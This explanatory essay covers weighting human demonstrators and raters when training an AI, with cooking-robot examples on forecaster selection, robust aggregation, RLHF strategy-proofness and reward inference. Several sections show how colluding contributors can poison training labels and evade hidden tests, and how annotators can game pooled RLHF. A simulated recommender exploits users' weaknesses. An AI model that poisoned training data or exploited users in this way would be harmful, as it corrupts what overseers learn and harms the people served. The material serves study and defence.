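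Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on data from a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 current events. They calculated weights for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, and predicted each event using weights based on the other events.

| Method | People with weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 88.3 |
| Equal weights for positive contributors | 220 | 86.5 |
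| Equal weights | 420 | 83.7 |
| Accuracy weights, most accurate people only | 220 | 80.1 |
| Accuracy weights | 420 | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between equal weights and a perfect score, and about 60% of that improvement came from choosing whom to include. Accuracy weights may have done poorly partly because the website let volunteers choose which events to forecast, so someone could earn a high score by choosing easy ones. Contribution weights compare each person with others who forecast the same event, which removes most of this advantage.

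The team then forecast 90 new events, updating the weights after each event resolved. Contribution weights averaged 87.9 and equal weights 83.6, and contribution weights did better on 71 events. The paper reports a 39% improvement, but its formula gives 26% for these averages. On the 16 economic events, contribution weights did worse, averaging 78.6 against 83.7.

Results were similar for professional forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. For inflation, contribution weights scored 61.0 and equal weights 57.9, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over the categories scores 57.2. Equal weights for the six biggest contributors scored highest, at 62.6, but Budescu and Chen arrived at the number six only after seeing the results. For economic growth, contribution weights and equal weights both scored below 57.2, and the panel knew too little about growth for any weighting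 to help much.

*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) compared ten ways of choosing forecasters in 30 tests on US and European surveys. A method that removed people one at a time, recalculating after each removal, had a mean squared error 0.74 times the whole panel's. Weighting positive contributors equally gave 0.89, and weighting by contribution gave 0.96 with much more variation. Averaging the forecasts of the few people who had been most accurate over the previous four quarters gave 0.84, so past accuracy can be a good way to choose people when everybody forecasts the same things.

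The gains in this comparison are probably inflated. In 24 of the 30 tests, people forecast a figure for a calendar year, and most methods chose forecasters by the error of their forecast from one quarter earlier. That earlier forecast was usually for the same year, so measuring its error required knowing the figure that the chosen group was about to predict.

### Elite forecasters

A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions over four seasons of about nine months each. After each season, one research team, the Good Judgment Project, selected the top 2% of its forecasters as an elite group.

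*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared elite groups with groups of other forecasters three times as large. Some groups took part in polls, where people work in teams, state probabilities and receive scores. Others traded in prediction markets, where the forecast is the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. The elite groups were more accurate in both systems, and the choice of people affected accuracy much more than the choice of system.

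The market result helps rule out teamwork as the whole explanation, since market traders worked individually. The method of selection also didn't matter much. People who earned elite status by making money in a market later forecast about as well in polls as people who earned it through polls.

This is good evidence that past accuracy can identify a small group of people who will outperform a larger one. But identifying them took several seasons and hundreds of questions, and a company testing cooks on ten dishes has no comparable track record to use.

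### Conditions for unequal weights

The smaller the difference in skill between two people, the more testing the company needs before estimated weights beat equal weights. It needs about 23 test tasks if the expert's best weight is 0.6 and about 98 if it is 0.55. Halving the distance from an equal weight of 0.5 roughly quadruples the testing required, because the error in an estimated weight shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

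Shared errors make differences in skill harder to detect. Suppose the onions vary in ways that neither cook can see, which shifts both cooks' errors by the same random amount, with a variance of 10. For cooks with individual variances of 4 and 6, the best weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, and they still reduce the variance by only 0.1 compared with equal weights. But by Elliott and Liao's formula, estimating those weights by regression now adds 12.4/T to the variance instead of 2.4/T, where T is the number of test tasks. The company therefore needs about 124 tasks, instead of 24, for the estimated weights to match equal weights.

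Skill must also last long enough for a record to be useful. Huang and colleagues recommend unequal weights for judges whose accuracy is known and stable. In Budescu and Chen's inflation data, about a fifth of regular forecasters had below-par scores overall but contributed positively most of the time. Some started badly and improved, while others started well and got worse. A long record averages out luck but also includes periods when the person was better or worse than now. The whole record was a better guide than the latest question in Mannes and colleagues' laboratory data, but not in their economic data, where conditions changed over decades.

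A record must be relevant as well as long. Among the European forecasters, 27% contributed positively on both inflation and growth, 32% on neither and 41% on only one. If the two skills were unrelated, about 23% would have contributed positively on both. Even within economics, then, a forecaster's record on one only weakly predicted their record on the other, which is a further reason to test frying and seasoning separately.

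### Moving part of the way from equal weights

A company doesn't have to choose between equal weights and estimated ones. It can use

weight = W × estimated weight + (1 − W) × equal weight

where W rises from 0 towards 1 as the record grows. Budescu and Chen suggest a rule of this kind for people with few forecasts. For two people, if d is the distance of the best weight from ½ and v is the mean squared error of the estimated weight, a good choice is W = d²/(d² + v).

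For the cooks with variances of 4 and 6, d² is 0.01 and v is 0.0215 with ten test tasks, so W is about 0.3. This gives the combined estimate a variance of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for equal weights and 2.62 for the full estimated weights. With 100 tasks, W rises to about 0.8. For the cooks with variances of 4 and 16, W is almost 0.9 after only ten tasks. Nobody knows d in practice, so the company has to guess it from how much skill varied among earlier groups of cooks, or try several values of W and test them on separate tasks.

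Selecting a few people takes less information than weighting everyone, since the company only has to put people on the right side of a cut-off. But it discards what the others know. The loss is small when a large panel has answered the same question, and larger when each cook has recorded different situations. If the only person who recorded how to rescue a curdled sauce falls below the cut-off, the robot loses its only example, which a reduced weight would have kept.

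## Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

Past performance is useful for weighting honest people because they don't choose when to make mistakes. A dishonest person can cook well when somebody may be checking and badly when it matters. Dishonest people can also coordinate, so their mistakes are not independent.

*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) describes "crafty" adversaries who answer wrongly only on harder tasks, where a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Someone who lied every time would be less of a problem, because a learner could reverse their answers once the pattern was identified.

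### Six colluders and four honest cooks

Suppose ten cooks each say whether to lower the heat under the same 100 pans. Four are honest and independently right 90% of the time. The other six want the robot to fail. They answer correctly on the 80 ordinary pans, but all six give the wrong answer on the 20 pans where the onions are about to burn.

An agreement-based method such as Dawid and Skene's usually starts by treating the majority as right. Here the six colluders are always the majority.

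| | Real accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary pans | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colluder | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Each honest cook | 90% | 90% | 74% |

An honest cook agrees with the colluders on 90% of the ordinary pans and 10% of the others, or (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1)/100 = 0.74 of all pans. Further rounds of estimation don't change this, because an estimated accuracy of 100% gives the colluders infinite weight. A better starting guess would not solve the problem either, because the log-likelihood is about 160 higher with the wrong accuracies than with the true ones. This happens because the model treats six coordinated answers as six independent successes. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that the model also assumes constant behaviour, an assumption the colluders violate.

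Test tasks can also fail to expose colluders. If the company takes ten test tasks from the ordinary pans, every colluder gets full marks, while an honest cook has only a 35% chance of doing so. Hiding the tests at random among all the pans works better, provided the colluders can't recognise them. Ten hidden tests would then have only about a 10% chance of missing all 20 sabotaged pans, but a 90% chance of missing the sabotage if the colluders spoiled just one pan in a hundred.

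### What a few trusted ratings can buy

Suppose the company has thousands of soup recordings and asks its contributors to rate one another's. Its own chef, whom it trusts, has time to rate only a few. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied this kind of problem in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, possibly less than half. The rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The aim is to find the best fraction β of the recordings.

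Reliable raters roughly agree on which recordings are best, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of all raters. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, so there are at most two if α = 0.4. The learner then uses the chef's ratings of some randomly chosen recordings to decide which cluster to trust.

The clusters are hard to find because two raters will have rated hardly any of the same recordings. The algorithm therefore estimates the missing ratings, using the fact that the reliable raters' complete lists would look alike. It also limits how many recordings each rater can place in the top group. Otherwise a spammer who rated half the recordings highly would have more influence than an honest rater who rated only a tenth highly.

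With quality measured from 0 to 1, the chosen recordings are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, with 99% probability. If there are as many raters as recordings, the work required is of the order of

ratings by each contributor: 1/(β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the chef: log(1/(αβε))/(β ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the collection. The guarantee requires the reliable raters to make independent errors and to rank recordings in roughly the same order as the chef. If the reliable raters are a minority, the chef's ratings are necessary. Without them, the colluders could copy the reliable raters' whole pattern of ratings with the recordings shuffled, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which pattern was real.

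The main practical limit is the number of recordings each contributor must rate. For α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the chef rates about 780 recordings and each contributor rates about 310,000, if we ignore the unknown constants in the formulas. Accepting ε = 0.2 reduces these numbers to about 160 and 20,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the chef's share is close to the minimum possible but that the contributors' share probably isn't, so a better algorithm might make the method practical.

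### When the best answer is a list

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), by the same three researchers, extends the idea to estimates of averages and other quantities. It assumes that a fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest and that the rest could be anything. If most of the data are honest, the learner can estimate the average of the honest data to within a constant multiple of σ, a limit on how widely those data vary.

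If half the data or less are honest, the learner may be unable to find a single answer. Suppose half the cooks fry onions for about 10 minutes and the other half for about 20, with the same spread. The learner can't tell from the recordings which half is honest, but it can return both 10 and 20, knowing that one is about right. This approach is called list-decodable learning. The list can be short because fake data that resemble the honest data can't shift the estimate far, and fake data that are very different form a separate cluster that the learner can list separately.

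A few trusted recordings can then be enough to identify the right candidate. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to log m, where m is the number of candidates. If honest frying times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a single trusted recording is closer to the right candidate than to the wrong one 99.4% of the time.

When honest data are a minority, this approach can only guarantee an error of the order of σ/√α, which is about 3.2 minutes here with α = 0.4. Adding more untrusted recordings doesn't reduce that error. The average of ten trusted recordings has a typical error of only 2/√10 = 0.63 minutes, so to estimate a single number, the company would do better to ignore the untrusted ones.

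Untrusted data become useful when the learner must estimate many numbers at once. For 1,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 2, ten trusted recordings give a combined error of about 2 × √(1000/10) = 20, while the error from the list stays around 3.2. By this rough comparison, the untrusted recordings help when there are fewer than about α × 1,000 = 400 trusted ones. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) confirms that earlier methods produced lists of low accuracy, which left a large error even after trusted data were used to pick the best candidate.

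### Why weights based on reports invite exaggeration

People may mislead a system to get more of what they want, even if they have no wish to sabotage it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls annotators strategic agents once they understand how the system combines their answers. The usual system is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a model learns from their pooled choices.

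Suppose one diner prefers salty soup by 1 unit of reward and another prefers mild soup by 3 units. If both answer honestly with β = 1, the first picks salty soup 73% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A model trained on equal numbers of their choices serves salty soup (73 + 5)/2 = 39% of the time. If the first diner claims to prefer salty soup every time, the share rises to 52%. If the second then claims to prefer mild soup every time, the share falls to 50%, and the model no longer reflects that the second diner cares three times as much.

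In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that under pooled RLHF with a fixed weight for each person, somebody who makes random errors when honest always gains by exaggerating a little more, however much they already exaggerate. A rule that counts only which option each person prefers removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the designer must fix the weights before seeing anybody's answers.

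Weights that depend on demonstrators' answers give them another reason to lie. If a cook's answers count for more when he agrees with the others, he can agree with them about every pan he doesn't care about, then use the extra weight to get chilli into the soup.

Such weights are safer when later events show who was right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app whose users report how likely a road is to be congested. Sensors in the road later show whether it was, and the app reduces each user's weight according to how inaccurate the report was. Hao and Duan prove that users who want long-term influence then do best by reporting their real beliefs. With a squared penalty, for example, a user who believes congestion has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² for reporting r,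 which is smallest at r = 0.7.

They also prove that the app's total excess loss, compared with following the most accurate user, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess loss per round after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was after 100. With agreement-based weights or a median of the reports, that average may not shrink at all.

This method needs outcomes that someone can check, which rules out matters of taste such as the chilli. The proof also assumes that users want influence or payment for its own sake, so it doesn't cover someone who reports accurately for a year in order to tell one important lie.

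### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. Suppose half of all soups are good, and each honest taster independently judges a soup correctly 80% of the time. Two honest tasters then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.5 if one of them guesses. One possible payment is the logarithm of how much more likely your answer makes the other person's:

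- If the answers match, the payment is log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31.
- If they differ, it is log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45.

When the other taster is honest, an honest answer earns 0.07 on average, a random one −0.07 and a deliberately false one −0.21. A taster therefore does best by answering honestly, even though nobody finds out which soups were good.

The tasters can earn more by colluding to say "good" every time without tasting anything. They then always match and earn 0.31, more than four times the honest payment. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty earns at least as much on average as any other equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning on their own. But the proof assumes that whoever calculates the payments interprets the answers correctly. Here, that person would have to realise that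 the tasters were saying "good" regardless of the soup, and stop treating their agreement as informative.

The organiser in this example also has to know how often honest tasters agree. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. In its simplest form, the payment is

log(share who gave your answer ÷ typical predicted share) + Σ share × log(your predicted share ÷ share)

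The typical prediction is a geometric mean, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. Someone who likes chilli can reasonably treat their taste as evidence that others like it too. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, which makes an honest "yes" their best answer.

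Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and answer honestly. In a small group, colluders can exploit the scoring formula. Suppose six of ten people say "yes" and predict that only 1% will, while the four honest people say "no" and predict that 25% will say "yes". The colluders' false predictions make "yes" look surprisingly common, so each colluder scores 0.71 and each honest person scores -1.07.

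Asking people about their expertise raises a similar problem. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) study a manager who wants to pay experts more than beginners but can't tell them apart. They show that if a contract makes honesty an equilibrium no matter what workers know about each other, it also has an equilibrium in which everybody claims to be an expert.

However, many people dislike lying. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 90 papers in which people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In their own experiment with 159 people, some workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", while others typed "Option A" or "Option B", which had the same consequences. The explicit wording made workers more truthful, so requiring contributors to state their experience in plain words is an easy precaution. But the participants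 earned less than $14 on average, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who could gain a lot by lying.

### The price of strategy-proof learning

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing RLHF methods for people with different preferences lack this property. Their example amounts to two diners with a menu of two soups, where one diner cares only about salt and the other only about chilli.

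| | First diner (salt) | Second diner (chilli) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed soup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Salty soup | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both diners are honest, the learner picks the mixed soup because it has the higher total. But if the first diner pretends to dislike chilli as much as he likes salt, his reported value for the mixed soup falls to 0. The mixed soup then totals 0.5 and the salty soup 0.75, so he gets the salty soup. With one of the two methods, a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

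Making a method strategy-proof, so that no one gains by misleading it, can reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their proof builds on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person works badly when everyone else disagrees with that person, and choosing between two options works badly when both are nearly worthless.

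Strategy-proof voting also performs badly when a few people care much more than the rest. Suppose nine diners each prefer peanut oil by 1 unit, while the tenth is allergic and would lose 100. A majority vote chooses the peanut oil. A rule that weighed how strongly people felt would reject it, but then anyone could get their way by falsely claiming an allergy.

Real disagreements may be less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much reward is lost under one strategy-proof rule, which in effect follows a randomly chosen person on each question. They used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language-model answers. In all four datasets, the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable total reward, and it lost less where majorities were larger. The calculation measures the loss when people are honest, but not how much lying the rule would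 prevent.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise based on the median. Suppose five diners want saltiness levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the diner who wants 9 asks for 100 instead, the average rises from 5.4 to 23.6, but the median stays at 5. Their method estimates each person's reward function separately and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best guaranteed result, given the uncertainty in those estimates.

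With k people, d features and n comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Adding people reduces the first term but increases the second. With ten times as many people, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

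The guarantee also requires that the learner can adjust each feature independently. The menu with two soups fails this condition, because choosing more salt means giving up all the chilli. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also only limits what people can gain by lying, on the grounds that full strategy-proofness is usually too restrictive. Neither guarantee is designed to stop a coordinated majority; for example, if six of ten diners agree to demand a saltiness of 9, the median is 9.

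## Telling a mistake from a different aim

A cook who puts chilli in every pot may like hot soup, or may like mild soup and keep mistaking the chilli for paprika. Recordings of his cooking look the same either way. A robot built to please him should add chilli only if he likes hot soup.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can never show whether a person made a mistake or had a different aim. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

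### Every reward function fits

The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings would add nothing. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour under some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

Suppose the careless cook leaves the heat up when the onions turn golden. The table lists one sensible account of her behavior and four others that fit it equally well.

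| Account of the cook | Reward for lowering | Reward for leaving | How she plans | What a robot pursuing that reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1 | 0 | Aims for the higher reward but forgets the pan | Lowers the heat |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Leaves the heat up, whatever the rewards | Either |
| Perfectly rational | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward | Leaves the heat up |
| Perfectly perverse | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower reward | Lowers the heat |
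| Careless, with the signs reversed | −1 | 0 | Aims for the lower reward but forgets the pan | Leaves the heat up |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, rational and perverse accounts degenerate. The perverse account leads to the right action here only by luck. If the robot applied that account to the expert, who lowers the heat, it would infer that she hates golden onions and would burn them.

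The robot can't rule out a large loss by choosing a cautious policy either. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest regret on this pan is 2. A robot that always takes the same action could lose the full 2, and one that tosses a coin could still lose 1 on average.

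### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Here an explanation is a planner paired with a reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. If a pair fits the behaviour, a program that generates the pair needs only a little extra code to generate the behaviour, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. So the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

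The degenerate accounts come very close to that minimum. For example, a programmer can build the perfectly rational one by taking the program for the behaviour and adding a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the cook does and 0 to everything else. A sensible account has to specify more, such as when and how often she forgets the pan.

The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, but the examples for it are persuasive. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

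The argument against simplicity doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely lengthens a program, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell a cook who wants golden onions from one who wants burnt ones. The label-swap problem in estimating expertise has the same structure.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If a program's running time counts towards its complexity, the degenerate accounts are still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes them, but a mixture of them can still meet the requirement, such as one that treats the cook as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest. The proofs assume a programming language that can express steps such as a change of sign briefly. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is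 the shortest, but they would already need to know that account.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

A learner therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Boltzmann model is one, since it assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones. Reward inference can still work, but the reward it infers depends partly on the model the learner assumes.

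Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give more examples of such assumptions: a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is bad; moral values matter more than tastes; and a person would want to be rid of unconscious prejudices. They think that a full list would be far too long to write by hand, and that a learner needs at least some labelled examples. Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

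Their simulation shows what can happen when a system caters to people's behaviour instead of their aims. A recommender picked one video a day for each of 150 simulated users, who were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or exploited their weaknesses. A system that knew both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else (their average reward was −2.4, where 0 is the value of their other activities). When a system always picked the video they would like most, users finished only 46%, but their average reward was about 3. The result partly follows from the design, because giving in to a weakness earned the users nothing.

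People's shared judgments of error could supply some of the labels. Nearly everybody who watches the onions burn will call it a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions about one another, but they also cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In other studies they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers who like mild soup might also label the chilli a mistake.

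Tasks with a known reward can supply more evidence. Suppose the company asks the careless cook to keep some onions golden and to char others, and she succeeds nine times out of ten at each. Her behaviour changes with the goal, so she isn't indifferent to it, and the change is in the right direction, so she isn't perverse. Her occasional failures show that she isn't perfectly rational either. This still assumes that she accepted the goals she was given and that she plans the same way when pursuing her own.

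The company could also ask the fifth cook whether he meant to add the chilli. His answer is one more piece of behaviour, so to use it the company must assume that he is sincere and knows what he likes, which is a mild assumption in the case of chilli.

Evidence about how somebody reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. She calls in both cases, but we could infer that she wanted the money if her decision procedure used only the cards, or that she wanted Bob to win if it used only his manner. Reading a procedure in a human brain, however, would first require knowing what its parts stand for.

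### A good cook with a weight of zero

A learner that weights people by reliability can mistake a different aim for error and give that person less influence. Suppose each of the five cooks chooses what they prefer 95% of the time. Half of their recorded choices are about how hot to cook the onions, which they all want golden. The other half are about whether to add chilli, which the fifth cook wants and the other four don't. The learner assumes that all five share one reward function and has correctly worked out what the majority wants.

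By that standard, the fifth cook is right about the heat 95% of the time and about chilli 5% of the time. His overall accuracy is 50%, so his log-odds weight is zero, the same as for someone who decided by tossing a coin.

A smaller disagreement also costs him much of his weight:

| Share of choices on which his aim differs | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent accuracy | 95% | 86% | 72.5% | 59% | 50% |
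| Log-odds weight | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0 |

Giving him a weight of zero also removes his say on everything else. If the other four split evenly over how salty the soup should be, his vote should settle it, but the learner counts a tie. The learner also ignores what he knows about frying, even though he knows as much about it as anybody.

A separate weight for each topic restores his influence over the heat but makes the chilli problem worse. His weight on seasoning becomes −2.94, so the learner treats every pot of spicy soup he makes as evidence that people want it mild. This is right if he has been confusing the jars, because reaching for the chilli then shows that he wanted paprika, but if he likes chilli, the learner counts his preference as evidence for the opposite.

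### Predicting what somebody will like

Other people's opinions can still help a learner predict one person's tastes. *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) tested this with music and short films. According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a business school's summary of the research, 108 people rated pieces of music in one study. In the other, people saw clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and watched them a week later. In both studies, a simple average of other people's judgments could predict what a given person would like.

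In Müller-Trede and colleagues' model, the benefit of other people's opinions depends on how finely a person distinguishes between options, how diverse the crowd is and how similar its tastes are to the person's own. According to the summary, almost any opinions help with something unfamiliar, while similar people's opinions are better for something the person knows well. Ten to fifteen opinions may be enough.

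People seem to follow a similar pattern when they choose advisers. In the four experiments of *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, participants chose music based on recommendations. Those with finely discriminating tastes preferred a similar person's opinion to the majority's, and the others did so less. People may not be best served by choosing this way.

The difficulty is finding out who is similar. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) gives an invented example in which Sofia is choosing between two films that her five friends have already rated. On average, the friends rate *Batman* higher, by 3.2 to 2.6. Bob, whose ratings of three other films match Sofia's exactly, prefers *Fantastic Four*. But John's and Linda's ratings of those three films correlate with Sofia's at 0.98 and 0.93, and both strongly prefer *Batman*. Three films are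 too few to show which friend's taste is really like hers.

To see how much shared experience is enough, Analytis and colleagues used 14,000 people's ratings of the same 100 jokes. They divided the people into communities of 250 and let each simulated person compare tastes with the others on 5 to 75 jokes. They then tested how often different rules predicted which of two other jokes the person would find funnier, repeating the procedure 2,000 times. Copying a random person's preference was right about 54% of the time, so people shared a little of their sense of humour.

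After people had compared five jokes, the best rule for more than four-fifths of them was to average everybody, or everybody whose ratings correlated positively with their own. Weighting others by similarity and averaging the ten most similar people both overtook the plain average after about 15 jokes. After 75 jokes, the broad averages were best for only 10% of people. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best rule, however many jokes people had compared.

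These figures vary widely between people. Averaging everybody predicted more than 70% of choices for people with mainstream tastes but did worse than chance for people whose tastes were opposed to the majority's. For the second group, the ten most similar people were the best guide even after few jokes. For a newcomer with ordinary tastes, the learner should therefore start from the average and give similar people more weight as the record grows. It should switch much sooner for somebody like the fifth cook, although it can't know at the start that he is unusual.

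All of this evidence comes from ratings of jokes, and only about a fifth of the website's users had rated all 100. People may disagree more or less about seasoning than about humour, but the method should still apply. Unlike a ranking of people from better to worse, it gives each person a different weight for each target, so Bob can count heavily when the learner predicts Sofia's tastes and not at all when it predicts somebody else's.

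### Whether some people are better judges of ends

Some disagreements about ends don't look like matters of taste. Suppose one cook has studied ethics and believes that serving meat is wrong, while the other four see nothing wrong with it. An argument for giving her extra weight needs four premises:

1. The question has a right answer that doesn't depend on whom we ask.
2. Some people find the right answers to such questions more reliably than others.
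3. Other people can identify them.
4. Their judgments should then count for more in the decision.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath accepts that moral questions have right answers. She told Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that if they didn't, adopting someone else's moral opinion would be like deciding to enjoy a food because someone else called it good. The premise is less demanding than it sounds, because, as *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out, some philosophers derive morality from commitments that anyone who acts must have, and on that view too the answer is the same for everyone.

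Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends the second premise by starting from decisions people make alone. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may spend weeks gathering facts, looking for biases and talking to friends. They do this to become a better judge of the question, so they must expect their later self to be more reliable than their present one. Moral philosophers do the same work for longer, with more training, better access to earlier arguments and colleagues who look for flaws. Lohmar concludes that if the later self is a better judge, moral philosophers should be better judges than the average person too.

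Lohmar's argument is weakest where it moves from a later self to a philosopher. We trust our later selves partly because they start from our values and apply them more carefully. A philosopher who starts from different values may reflect just as well and reach conclusions we never would. Lohmar also relies on how plausible the improvement seems and doesn't measure accuracy, and he allows that his case doesn't show philosophers to be as reliable as engineers or doctors.

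McGrath herself objects to the third premise. According to Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), McGrath grants that moral experts may exist but denies that we can identify them, because we would need an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Analysts can score forecasters once the predicted events happen or fail to happen, but no comparable event will show whether serving meat was wrong. Philosophers have long studied such questions and still disagree.

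Philosophers call a related difficulty the credentials problem. A person who needs moral advice can't check whether it is right, because checking it takes the judgement that would make the advice largely unnecessary.

One reply is that we can recognise bad judgment without an agreed list of right answers. Sherman notes that McGrath concedes several cases. We can discount a moral view if it rests entirely on bad arguments, and probably if it rests on clearly false beliefs. Opponents of slavery could reasonably discount the opinions of people with money invested in the slave trade, because financial interests distort judgment on other subjects too. But this seldom settles a dispute. Defenders of slavery could have made their views logically consistent, and McGrath doubts that in any current controversy one side clearly depends on errors of this kind.

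Another reply appeals to knowledge. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the best moral theory. We could test people on this if philosophers agreed which theory was best, but they don't, so the test would favour people who share its writer's views. Reflection is easier to observe, since we can check whether somebody has spent time on a question and considered the objections. If Lohmar is right, such reflection is some evidence of reliability, but we can't use it to choose between two people who have both reflected carefully and still disagree.

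Giving up on moral experts also has a drawback. Sherman points out that if everybody's moral judgment is equally reliable, a large majority is probably right. In a 2014 poll, a large majority of Americans called human cloning wrong. Sherman has doubts about cloning but doesn't think it is inherently wrong, and on this assumption would have to become confident that it is. Giving everybody's judgment equal weight as evidence therefore favours popular views. An equal say in the decision is different, because people can accept losing a vote without concluding that they were mistaken.

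The fourth premise can fail even if the other three hold. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects the argument that moral experts can't exist because nobody can clearly identify them. But Archard thinks philosophers shouldn't want others to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. On this view, the cook who has studied ethics should try to persuade the others, but her vote should count the same as theirs.

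### Expert weight on means and equal say on ends

One response is to give reliable people's views more weight in predicting what an action will lead to, and everyone's views equal weight in judging how good the result would be.

Suppose the robot can drop a whole chilli into the pot and lift it out before serving. The extra flavour is worth 1 unit to the fifth cook. If the soup turns hot, each of the other four loses 0.5. The expert says that the soup will stay mild, and two average cooks say that it will turn hot. If the expert again has β = 3 and the others β = 1, the evidence favours her by about 2.7 to 1, as it did over the heat, so from even odds the chance of hot soup is 0.27. The expected total is 1 − 0.27 × 2 = 0.46, so the robot should use the chilli. If the expert also had β = 1, the chance would be 0.73 and the total −0.46, so the robot should leave the chilli out. The expert's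 knowledge changes the decision, although her enjoyment counts for no more than anybody else's.

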